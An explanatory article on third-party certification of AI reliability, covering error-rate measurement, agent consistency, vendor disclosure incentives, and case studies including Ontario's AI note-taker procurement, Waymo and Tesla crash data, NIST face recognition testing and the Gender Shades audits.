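# Third-party certification of AI reliability: how developers and high-risk customers respond to outside audits

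## Audits, certificates and error rates

In third-party certification of AI reliability, an outside body examines an AI system, or the company that makes it, against a published standard and puts its finding in writing. This is meant to give buyers better evidence than the word of the seller, who knows far more about how often the system fails. Food safety and information security have had such certificates for years, but AI certification is still new. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimated the country's whole market for checking AI systems at some 524 companies and about £1 billion of value added in 2024. Independent assessors were a fairly small part of that market.

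Suppose a vendor offers a hospital some software that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes, and says the notes are 98% accurate. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 73% used such software in 2025. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from an outside developer other than their medical-records supplier.

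To check the 98% figure, the hospital would have to run the software on its own consultations and have clinicians mark the results. That requires a test environment. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* describes a study in which only 11 of the 25 US health-system executives interviewed said they had one suitable for other companies' AI. Some added that testing is hard when the AI is part of a larger vendor platform. The vendor may also not give the hospital access to the software. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* mentions vendors who instead ask for a hospital's data, process it themselves and send back the output.

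A figure that a vendor reports honestly can still mislead a hospital, because it was measured on patients other than the hospital's own. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes most failures of predictive performance in healthcare AI to differences between the test population and the population in use. It adds that well-resourced health systems check their models more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas. Banks have the same problem with models they did not build. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that third-party systems made up a third of all AI uses in the sector.

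### The terms and the parties

An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone who did not build or run it. An attestation is an accountant's signed opinion on whether a company's description of its controls is fair. A certificate is an outside body's statement that a product, process or organisation met a named standard on a given date. Accreditation is a higher body's recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial.

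*Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, differs in places. It allows a company to audit itself, and it uses "attestation" for any formal statement that something meets its requirements. A seller's statement about its own product is a "declaration". The vocabulary also classifies parties by their interest in the product. A hospital that tests software it may buy is a second party, while a third party must be independent of the seller and have no stake as a user. A consultant who works under the seller's control counts as the seller.

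Certification involves several parties. A scheme owner sets the scope, the requirements and the test methods. The owner can be a government, a trade association or the certifier itself. If it is the certifier, the same firm writes the rules and sells the testing. A certification body or audit firm does the testing, and an accreditation body vouches for the tester. The accreditation bodies' global association, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), ceased operations on 1 January 2026. A notice on IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) now directs readers to the Global Accreditation Cooperation.

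The company being audited commonly pays for the audit, although the customer has to rely on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, treats auditors' financial dependence on these companies as a problem and calls for other ways of paying them. It also calls for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Under the proposal, the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while outsiders, which would normally include hospitals, could get a summary or a redacted version. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

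### What a certificate can cover

A certificate can cover a product's measured performance, the controls around it, or the management of the organisation that makes it. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

An outside assessment can cover a product's performance, its controls or the organisation's management. To assess performance, someone runs the product on test cases and counts how often it goes wrong. Controls are particular safeguards, such as limits on who can open a patient's recording, and are usually covered by a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's security controls. To assess management, the certifier checks whether the organisation has procedures for finding and handling risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard of this type for AI, and ISO 27001 is the one for information security. Researchers have not agreed on terms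 for these differences. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) notes that earlier work separates "process audits" from "technology-oriented audits", but it reserves the word "audit" for the technology. A buyer who hears that a vendor "passed an audit" therefore learns little unless the vendor also says what the auditor examined.

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors of AI note-takers for doctors. During the selection, it gave every vendor the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals read the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the evaluators' comments and found at least one kind of inaccuracy for all 20 vendors. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made up information, including "no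 masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed masses.

Eleven of the 20 vendors had submitted no SOC report, ISO 27001 certificate or comparable security certification. The other nine had submitted at least one, and their notes also contained errors. Even having both documents would not have shown that a vendor's notes were accurate, because neither examination involves reading them. The scoring further hid the problem. Accuracy counted for 20 points out of 530, against 159 for a presence in Ontario, and had no minimum, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still reach the pass mark of 371.

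### Measuring an error rate

An error rate is the share of cases in a defined test in which a system gives a wrong or unacceptable result. A figure such as "98% accurate" has a fixed meaning only if it comes with a description of the task, the sample of cases, the rule for what counts as an error, and the uncertainty of the estimate.

The rule for counting errors can greatly change the reported figure. In Ontario, 17 of the 20 systems missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations, and six did so in both. The same notes give a figure of 85% or 30%, depending on how strictly one counts. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, reported only the 30% figure in its summary. Both figures are shares of vendors, and two recordings are too few to work out an error rate for any one product. The answer key can also be wrong. In τ-bench, a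 widely used test of customer-service agents, other researchers found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and models' scores rose when those tasks were removed.

The test sample should resemble the work the system will do, and the system should not have seen it before. In 2026 the US standards institute NIST started a programme that withholds its test data from the models until the test, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Ontario had less protection because vendors produced their notes from the recordings offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario pointed out that a vendor could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best attempt.

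Chance also affects test scores. If a system gets 95 of 100 cases right, its true accuracy is between roughly 89% and 98%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Published scores often leave out such a range, and NIST's *New Report* lists failure to quantify uncertainty accurately among the weaknesses of common benchmark reporting.

Test results are easiest to misread when there are no errors. If n independent cases produce no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true error rate is p, each case has a 1 − p chance of being error-free, so the chance that all n are error-free is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest error rate at which an error-free test would still occur one time in twenty. Once n is above about 30, the answer is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is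 almost exactly −3.

The statistician Hanley set out the rule in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died because a major blood vessel was injured. The data were still compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

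Under the rule, an AI vendor that claims at most one error in 1,000 needs about 3,000 cases without an error, since 3/n = 1/1,000 gives n = 3,000. Three hundred error-free cases only support a claim of at most one error in 100. If one error occurs, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the vendor needs about 4,700 cases with no second error to support the original claim. At five minutes a note, a clinician would need 250 hours to mark 3,000 notes, which partly explains why a hospital does not do it.

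Ontario's tests look weak by this measure. The shortcut doesn't work for only two recordings, but the full formula shows that a vendor with two perfect notes would have established only that its error rate was probably below 78%. The province was also preparing to use face recognition to verify people's identity online, based on a vendor test with 214 people, a group the vendor's own report called "too small". Even if that test had found no errors, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4% overall, and about 14% for a minority with 20 people in the test.

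All of this assumes that the cases are independent. Three thousand notes from one doctor, with one accent and one kind of patient, contain much less information than three thousand independent notes would.

### Accuracy and reliability

An average error rate doesn't show how a system's errors are distributed. Reliability is how consistently a system gives acceptable results across repeated tries, varied inputs and real conditions of use. Two systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability.

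An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, can have a low error rate per step and still make mistakes in many of its jobs. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete a job of ten independent steps without an error with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so about four jobs in ten will contain a mistake. To complete 95% of such jobs without an error, it would have to get about 99.5% of steps right. Real steps are rarely independent, and if errors cluster in the same hard cases, more than 60% of jobs will be free of errors. The 60% figure therefore shows the rough size of the problem but does not predict how a given product will perform.

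Repeated runs can reveal differences between agents with the same accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through two sets of agent tasks, five times per task. They scored consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. Suppose two agents each have 80% accuracy on ten tasks. One always solves the same eight and always fails the other two, so its consistency is 1 and a buyer can avoid using it for those two. The other succeeds four times in five on every task, so its consistency is 0.36 and the buyer can't tell which results to distrust.

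Consistency was low for all 15 models, even with deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. Many models also did worse when the researchers changed only the wording of the instructions. Over 24 months of releases, up to mid-2026, reliability improved much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the more open-ended ones. The researchers used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, so the size of the lag could differ elsewhere, but the distinction between reliability and accuracy doesn't depend on its size. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

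*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) advises banks to run any agent they are considering repeatedly, with more runs where mistakes would be more serious. It also advises setting minimum results before the runs begin, and it keeps the measures separate so that a good average cannot hide a bad score on, say, following rules.

### Why a certificate ages

A lift or a boiler stays much the same between inspections, but an AI product may change after it is certified. The vendor can replace the underlying model or rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. Customers also put the product to uses nobody tested. Even when the product stays the same, the systems around it can change. For example, an agent that relies on a hospital's data format can begin to fail when the hospital changes its records system. The sensitivity to rewording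 that Rabanser and colleagues measured suggests that even a small change to the prompt can make an old test result unsafe to rely on.

The C.D. Howe Institute reports that participants in its discussions pointed out that the Ontario findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025, and that accuracy and bias can change afterwards in either direction. *Frontier AI Auditing* also says that assessments of developers at a single moment can quickly become outdated, and argues for continuing assessment.

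Certification has long had procedures for checking whether a certificate still holds. The ISO/IEC vocabulary includes surveillance, which means repeating the checks so that a certificate stays valid, as well as suspension and withdrawal when a product no longer meets the requirements. But AI models can change so quickly that a yearly check misses several versions. A performance certificate would have to name at least the model version, the prompt, the use and the test date, so that a customer can tell whether it still applies to the product on offer. Customers must do much of the monitoring themselves, and many do not. In 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7% of US hospitals with machine-learning models evaluated accuracy for all or most of them, and 58.1% continued evaluating and monitoring after the software was in use.

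## Why a company publishes or withholds its error rate

A hospital that cannot test software itself has to rely on what the vendor publishes. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers have an incentive to publish nearly everything, even if no law requires it. If publishing costs nothing and buyers can trust the published figures, the best vendor publishes to set itself apart. Buyers then think less of the vendors who are still silent, so the second-best vendor gains by publishing too, and this continues until only the worst vendor is silent. Economists call this unravelling.

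In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman has several pieces of data about his product. He may describe them vaguely or leave some out, but he may not lie. Milgrom proved that if buyer and salesman each respond sensibly to the other, the salesman hides nothing that matters to the purchase. He can always report everything exactly, so he will say less only if the buyer then thinks at least as well of the product as the full facts would justify. Buyers therefore never underestimate the product. But buyers who understand the salesman's motives are right on average, so with no underestimates to balance them, there can be no overestimates either. Buyers avoid overestimating by assuming that any missing facts are as bad as the report allows, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

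### Five vendors

Suppose five vendors have error rates of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16%. Buyers pay 100, less 2 for each percentage point of error they expect, and they assume that a silent vendor has the average error rate of the silent vendors. If nobody publishes, buyers expect 6.2% errors and pay every vendor 87.6. The 1% vendor can get 98 by publishing, so it does, and the price for the other four drops to 85. The table shows how the process continues. At each stage, the silent vendor with the lowest error rate publishes if it would earn more by doing so, after costs, than buyers pay silent vendors.

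| Already published | Price for a silent vendor | Next vendor | Its income if publishing is free | If it costs 10 | If it costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 87.6 | 1% | 98 | 88 | 86 |
| 1% | 85 | 2% | 96 | 86 | 84 |
| 1, 2% | 81.3 | 4% | 92 | 82 | 80 |
| 1, 2, 4% | 76 | 8% | 84 | 74 | 72 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8% | 68 | 16% | 68 | 58 | 56 |

When publishing is free, every vendor gains from it except the 16% vendor, which gets 68 either way because buyers can work out its error rate from its silence. If publishing costs 10, perhaps because an outside laboratory has to run the test, only the 4% vendor publishes. The 8% vendor would keep 74 by publishing, but it gets 76 by staying silent along with the 16% vendor.

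At a cost of 12, the process never starts, because even the best vendor would keep only 86 by publishing, less than the 87.6 it gets by staying silent. But suppose the best three vendors already publish and buyers pay silent vendors 76. The 4% vendor keeps 80, so it would lose by going silent if buyers took it for one of the bad vendors. The same reasoning works for one, two or four publishing vendors, so any number from none to four can be stable. (Publication by four can also be stable at a cost of 10.) This assumes that buyers don't change their opinion of silent vendors when another vendor goes silent. If buyers recalculate the average each time, the worst of the publishing vendors always gains by dropping out, and only silence by all five is stable.

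A large buyer can get every vendor to publish by refusing to buy from any that withhold their figures. A vendor that withholds then earns nothing, so even the vendor with a 16% error rate prefers to publish and keep 56. The buyer could also organise one test for all five vendors to bring the cost down. Cutting the cost from 12 to 10 is enough to raise the number of vendors that will publish unprompted from none to three.

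If publishing costs each vendor 12, meeting the demand costs the five vendors 60 in total, while buyers pay 438 in total whether or not anyone publishes. Publishing is worth the expense only if buyers act on the error rates or vendors start making fewer errors. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on many markets, cites a proof that compulsory disclosure is wasteful when its cost is the only reason companies don't disclose.

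### What sellers do in other markets

Sellers often withhold information about their products even when publishing it costs little. Dranove and Jin describe the American market for salad dressing before nutrition labels became compulsory. Many makers of fattier dressings left the fat content off the bottle. Fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, and the fattiest lost significant sales once the law required a label. Buyers had evidently not assumed that a missing label meant the highest fat content.

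Cost explains even less for health maintenance organisations, a type of American health insurer. Only about half chose to disclose their quality through the national accreditation body. Some had already reported their data to the body but told it not to publish the data under their names. The insurers that allowed publication were better on average, but the two groups overlapped in quality, so a buyer who took non-disclosure as proof of poor quality would sometimes have been wrong.

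Compulsory disclosure can improve quality even if few customers switch. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants in 1998, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Most of the fall came from better hygiene in restaurants and home kitchens, and less of it came from customers moving to cleaner restaurants. Published ratings of health plans, however, led only 0.7% of retired federal employees to choose a different plan.

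### Good reasons and convenient ones

An AI vendor can give several reasons for not publishing its error rate, some of them good. One is that buyers may have nothing to compare the figure with, since vendors count errors differently and test on different patients. Hospital death rates have the same problem, because a large teaching hospital that admits sicker patients looks worse than it is. Statisticians try to correct for how sick patients are, but Dranove and Jin cite a study that got markedly different rankings from the same data by changing the correction. Once a common test exists, a vendor that doesn't take part, as some makers of legal research software have not, needs a different reason for withholding its error rate.

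Vendors also worry, reasonably, that a test will be unrepresentative or that rivals will game it. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. This gave hospitals a reason to turn away the sickest patients, and a study of national data found that hospitals did select their patients. When the US government began publishing some measures of nursing-home quality, those measures hardly improved and the unpublished ones got worse.

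AI vendors can game a set of tests by choosing which results to show. Milgrom analysed a buyer who has time to take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Likewise, if a vendor advertises its five best benchmark scores, buyers should assume that its other scores are no better than the lowest of the five. The risk of gaming is a good reason to distrust a single score and to keep test cases secret until the test. But a vendor is using that risk as an excuse if it cites it to object to a test on which it did badly while advertising its good results on similar tests.

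A vendor can publish a dated error rate for a named version of its model, even if the model changes every month and a yearly certificate is therefore doubtful, for the reasons given in the previous section. Vendors may also fear that one good result will commit them to publishing a worse one later, but that doesn't prevent them from publishing a dated figure either. A vendor that releases a new version every month presumably checks each one before customers get it, so it has already done most of the work needed to produce the figure.

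Legal liability is a real concern for vendors, but buyers have little reason to accept it as an excuse for withholding an error rate. A hospital needs that figure to decide how carefully its doctors should check the notes. A vendor that has published an error rate of 8% can hardly tell a court that it didn't know about the errors. Keeping the figure private may not help much, since a lawsuit can bring internal test results to light, so the vendor may be safest not measuring at all. Dranove and Jin discuss a similar risk with compulsory disclosure, where a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish every finding. Courts could weaken the incentive to avoid testing by treating a failure to test as seriously as a known defect.

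The most convenient reason for a vendor to withhold its error rate is that buyers don't notice, though vendors are unlikely to say so. If buyers in the example kept paying 87.6 to any silent vendor, however many others had published, the 8% vendor would lose 3.6 by publishing, even if publishing were free. Dranove and Jin suggest that many patients believe their own doctor or hospital is above average and see no need for evidence. A whole industry can benefit from such optimism. Cigarette makers, including those whose cigarettes were less harmful, were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking because the news would have reduced demand for every brand. If hospitals underestimate how often AI note-takers make mistakes, even the best vendor may prefer not to raise the subject.

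Some vendors may have no error rate to publish because they never tested for it. Milgrom's proof assumes that a buyer can check whether a vendor has reported everything it knows. AI buyers usually can't, so they can't tell a vendor that is withholding a bad result from one that never ran the test.

Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold a product's design or training data, but it seems a poor reason to withhold an error rate, because a rival could learn little from it about how the product works. Tesla has nevertheless persuaded a court that crash data can be a trade secret.

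### When the wrong sellers get certified

A buyer who doesn't have a product's error rate may look for a certificate instead. But if the certifier checks little, the certificate can appeal most to sellers who would look bad without one, a problem economists call adverse selection. Edelman (*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, 2009) looked for this among websites with the privacy seal of TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind.

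If a seal is informative, certified sites should be trustworthy more often than uncertified ones. Edelman checked this using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware, and it looked for scams and excessive pop-up advertisements. Edelman matched the results for about half a million popular sites with TRUSTe's list of members.

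By SiteAdvisor's measure, 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the 528,457 sites without it. The seal therefore gave visitors a reason to trust a site less. Complex sites have more ways to fail such tests and might also be more likely to seek a seal, so Edelman repeated the analysis with only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads, and certified sites still did worse.

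A stricter seal, BBBOnLine, had better results. Only 3 of its 287 sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although with so few failures the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' self-assessments. The stricter process also limited how many sites BBBOnLine could certify. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

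TRUSTe's membership seems to have become worse as it grew. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy according to SiteAdvisor's data, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and worse sites could benefit from it because users were slow to notice the change. This part of the study is less certain because he had no record of sites' past behavior and assumed they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

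TRUSTe, whose income came from the sites it certified, had reviewed 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without requiring any member to change its practices. In its reply to the study, TRUSTe called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy. It also said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, while TRUSTe would err the other way. The objection has some force, since SiteAdvisor marked sites down for sending people hundreds of emails a week, which TRUSTe's rules allowed. But few visitors would have known what the seal permitted. The US consumer regulator, the FTC (2015), later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

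A less exacting certificate can still be useful if the certifier does check. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) finds, in a theoretical model, that a profit-seeking certifier tests only some sellers, which leaves the market partly informed. In this model, a regulator who wanted the most openness would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would then get certified and buyers would have more reason to suspect those without a certificate.

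### Waymo and Tesla

Driverless cars allow a rough test of the theory because two companies have made opposite choices. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes comparisons between its crashes and those of human drivers and has commissioned outside audits. Tesla has asked NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, to keep much of its crash data confidential. The company sells driver-assistance software that a human must supervise and runs a robotaxi service, which NHTSA estimates has about 1,000 cars (*ODI Resume*, 2026).

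Waymo publishes good safety figures. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's count from September: 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles. An 82% reduction implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Waymo presents the figures as evidence that its technology "continues to outperform human benchmarks". It also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

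In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68% (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The study covered roughly 50 million miles, which implies about 64 Waymo crashes. With that number of crashes, chance alone could put the true difference anywhere between about 60% and 76%, even if the human figure were exact. Waymo's 82% figure covers different miles and may count different kinds of crash, so the two percentages don't contradict each other.

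The average also combines very different results from different cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception.

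Tesla's crash data exist because the law requires them. Since 2021, carmakers have had to report a crash to NHTSA if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact and the crash either hurt or killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the industry's total (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). Lambert points out that Tesla's systems have probably driven more miles than any other carmaker's, so the count alone doesn't show that its systems are more dangerous.

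Tesla blacks out the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the system was approved for that road on nearly all of its crash reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota hide almost none of their descriptions. In October 2025, two Teslas with driver assistance on came to a complete stop in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. Reporters at the news site Electrek identified the crashes from the fields left visible, but Tesla had blacked out the account of what happened (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*).

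When the *Washington Post* went to court for the missing fields, Tesla argued that rivals could use them to judge how well each version worked and to count its crashes, according to Electrek and to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. A federal judge largely agreed, ruling that software and hardware versions and crash descriptions could stay secret because their release would harm Tesla competitively, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge found that NHTSA had not shown such harm for the field about approved roads.

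The ruling makes trade secrets a valid legal reason for Tesla to withhold its crash data. That reason is less reassuring to customers, because a driver deciding whether to trust the latest version would want the same crash count that Tesla's rivals would want. The other carmakers' openness suggests that not everyone in the industry thinks disclosure is obviously harmful, although those companies report far fewer crashes and so have less to lose.

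Tesla does publish safety figures of its own. A letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "serious statistical problems" in them.

In May 2026, Tesla released the descriptions of all 17 robotaxi crashes it had reported. It had been the only operator of driverless cars to withhold every description. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them, though some were worrying. At least two happened while a remote operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A report from September 2026, about a car that hit a pothole in Dallas, also has a public description, so Tesla has released details more than once.

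Waymo's behaviour fits the theory, since a company with good results gains by publishing them. Tesla's fits less well, because it withheld descriptions of its robotaxi crashes even though they were mostly in its favour. The simplest version of the theory cannot explain that. Anyone who had assumed the worst about those crashes would have been too harsh, at least on the question of fault. Two companies with such different products can't show whether the theory is right, and a supervised system's crashes also depend on the driver.

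Tesla still withholds other information. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab, its new robotaxi, and that the public version of the reply contains no information. The Dutch vehicle regulator approved Tesla's supervised driving software in April 2026 but, Popa reports, sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so Dutch drivers can't read why the software was approved.

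## Face recognition: a public test of named vendors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software that companies submit and publishes the error rates under each company's name. The companies can't choose which of these results the public sees, whereas Waymo and Tesla have a large say in which of their crash figures are made public. NIST used to run the tests every two to four years. Since 2017 it has accepted software at any time, after companies asked for more frequent evaluation, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

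Entry is free and open to developers worldwide. To enter the video test described in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), developers had to sign an agreement, fit their software to a standard interface, run it through a validation package and submit it encrypted. NIST runs the software on photographs the developers never see, so they can't train on the test images or leave out the difficult ones.

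Because entry costs so little, the unravelling argument implies that middling vendors should take part as well as the best, and they do. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that Entrust's software ranked 178th in one category in January 2026, up from 289th for its previous version. Iris ID entered for the first time soon afterwards, and its best result, according to Biometric Update, was 112th among more than 350 algorithms.

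### False matches and missed matches

Face recognition software compares two photographs, gives them a similarity score, and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. It makes a false match when it reports a match for photographs of two different people, and a false non-match when the photographs show the same person but the score is too low.

Suppose a tester runs face recognition software on 1,000 pairs of photographs that each show one person, and a million pairs that each show two different people. The invented figures below give the errors at three thresholds. The last column applies each false match rate to a police search through 100,000 mugshots, none of which shows the suspect.

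| Threshold | Same-person pairs missed | False non-match rate | Different-person pairs matched | False match rate | False matches per police search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 80 | 10 | 1% | 100 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 90 | 30 | 3% | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

Raising the threshold from 70 to 90 makes the software miss six times as many true matches, but it cuts false matches by a factor of 1,000. The best setting depends on the use. Patrick Grother, who worked on the tests at NIST, told Route Fifty that in a search for a suspect, a high false match rate raises the chance of a false accusation, and a high false non-match rate makes the software ineffective.

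A vendor could make either error rate look good by moving the threshold. To prevent this, NIST sets every product's threshold to give the same false match rate, then compares their false non-match rates. In Iris ID's best category, the software missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

Even at that rate, a search through 12 million faces would produce about 12 false matches, so NIST tests searches separately. In July 2024, software from the Japanese company NEC missed the right person in 0.15% of searches, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026, the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised its results in the newest search test as proof of its "leadership". It reported first place in every mugshot category, including one with 12 million identities, and over 40% fewer errors on visa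 photographs than its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Outside researchers can also test named products without the makers' agreement, if the products are on public sale. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the three companies reported results on existing tests of gender classification in its documentation.

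Existing sets of test photographs contained few women with darker skin; in one set, IJB-A, they were 4.4% of the people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, of whom 21.3% were darker-skinned women. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale that the researchers then split into lighter and darker halves.

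The three products were right for 88% to 94% of all faces, but they did much worse on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's software misclassified 20.8% of these women and made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. The other two products misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. Poor photographs from some of the African parliaments might have explained this, so the researchers separately analyzed the South African portraits, which were consistent and of good quality. Microsoft's software still misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that group, and made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women.

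The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. All three released new versions within 190 days of receiving the results, and IBM did so in 66. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the share of faces each product misclassified.

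| Company | Named in 2018? | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

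The companies that the first study named had lower error rates in 2018 than the two it left out, Amazon and Kairos, and their error rates fell most for the demographic group with the worst results. Naming the companies may have helped, but this comparison can't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, and the researchers did not choose at random which companies to name. Kairos had responded publicly to the first study and seemed to take the problem seriously, yet its software still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

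Amazon released an updated product after the second study named it, according to *Saving Face* (2020), a paper on the ethics of such audits. This makes it more plausible that naming vendors influences what they do. *Saving Face* also suggests that the benefit may be narrow. Microsoft and Amazon both had their smallest differences between groups in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly tested them. Companies may be fixing only the errors that outsiders publish.

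A company's report of its own improvement also needs checking, as IBM's figure shows. IBM recreated the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers that its software scored above 99% confidence, which left out many of the hard cases.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition software to police, disputed the results of outside tests. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them. The ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80%. Amazon replied that police should use 99%, and that its own test at that setting had produced no false matches. This was a fair point about the software, but a police force could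 also leave the threshold at its default.

Amazon objected that Raji and Buolamwini had not tested the newest version of Rekognition, and that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising a face. The second objection is correct, and a good score on one task doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. But the objection doesn't show that Rekognition recognised all groups equally well.

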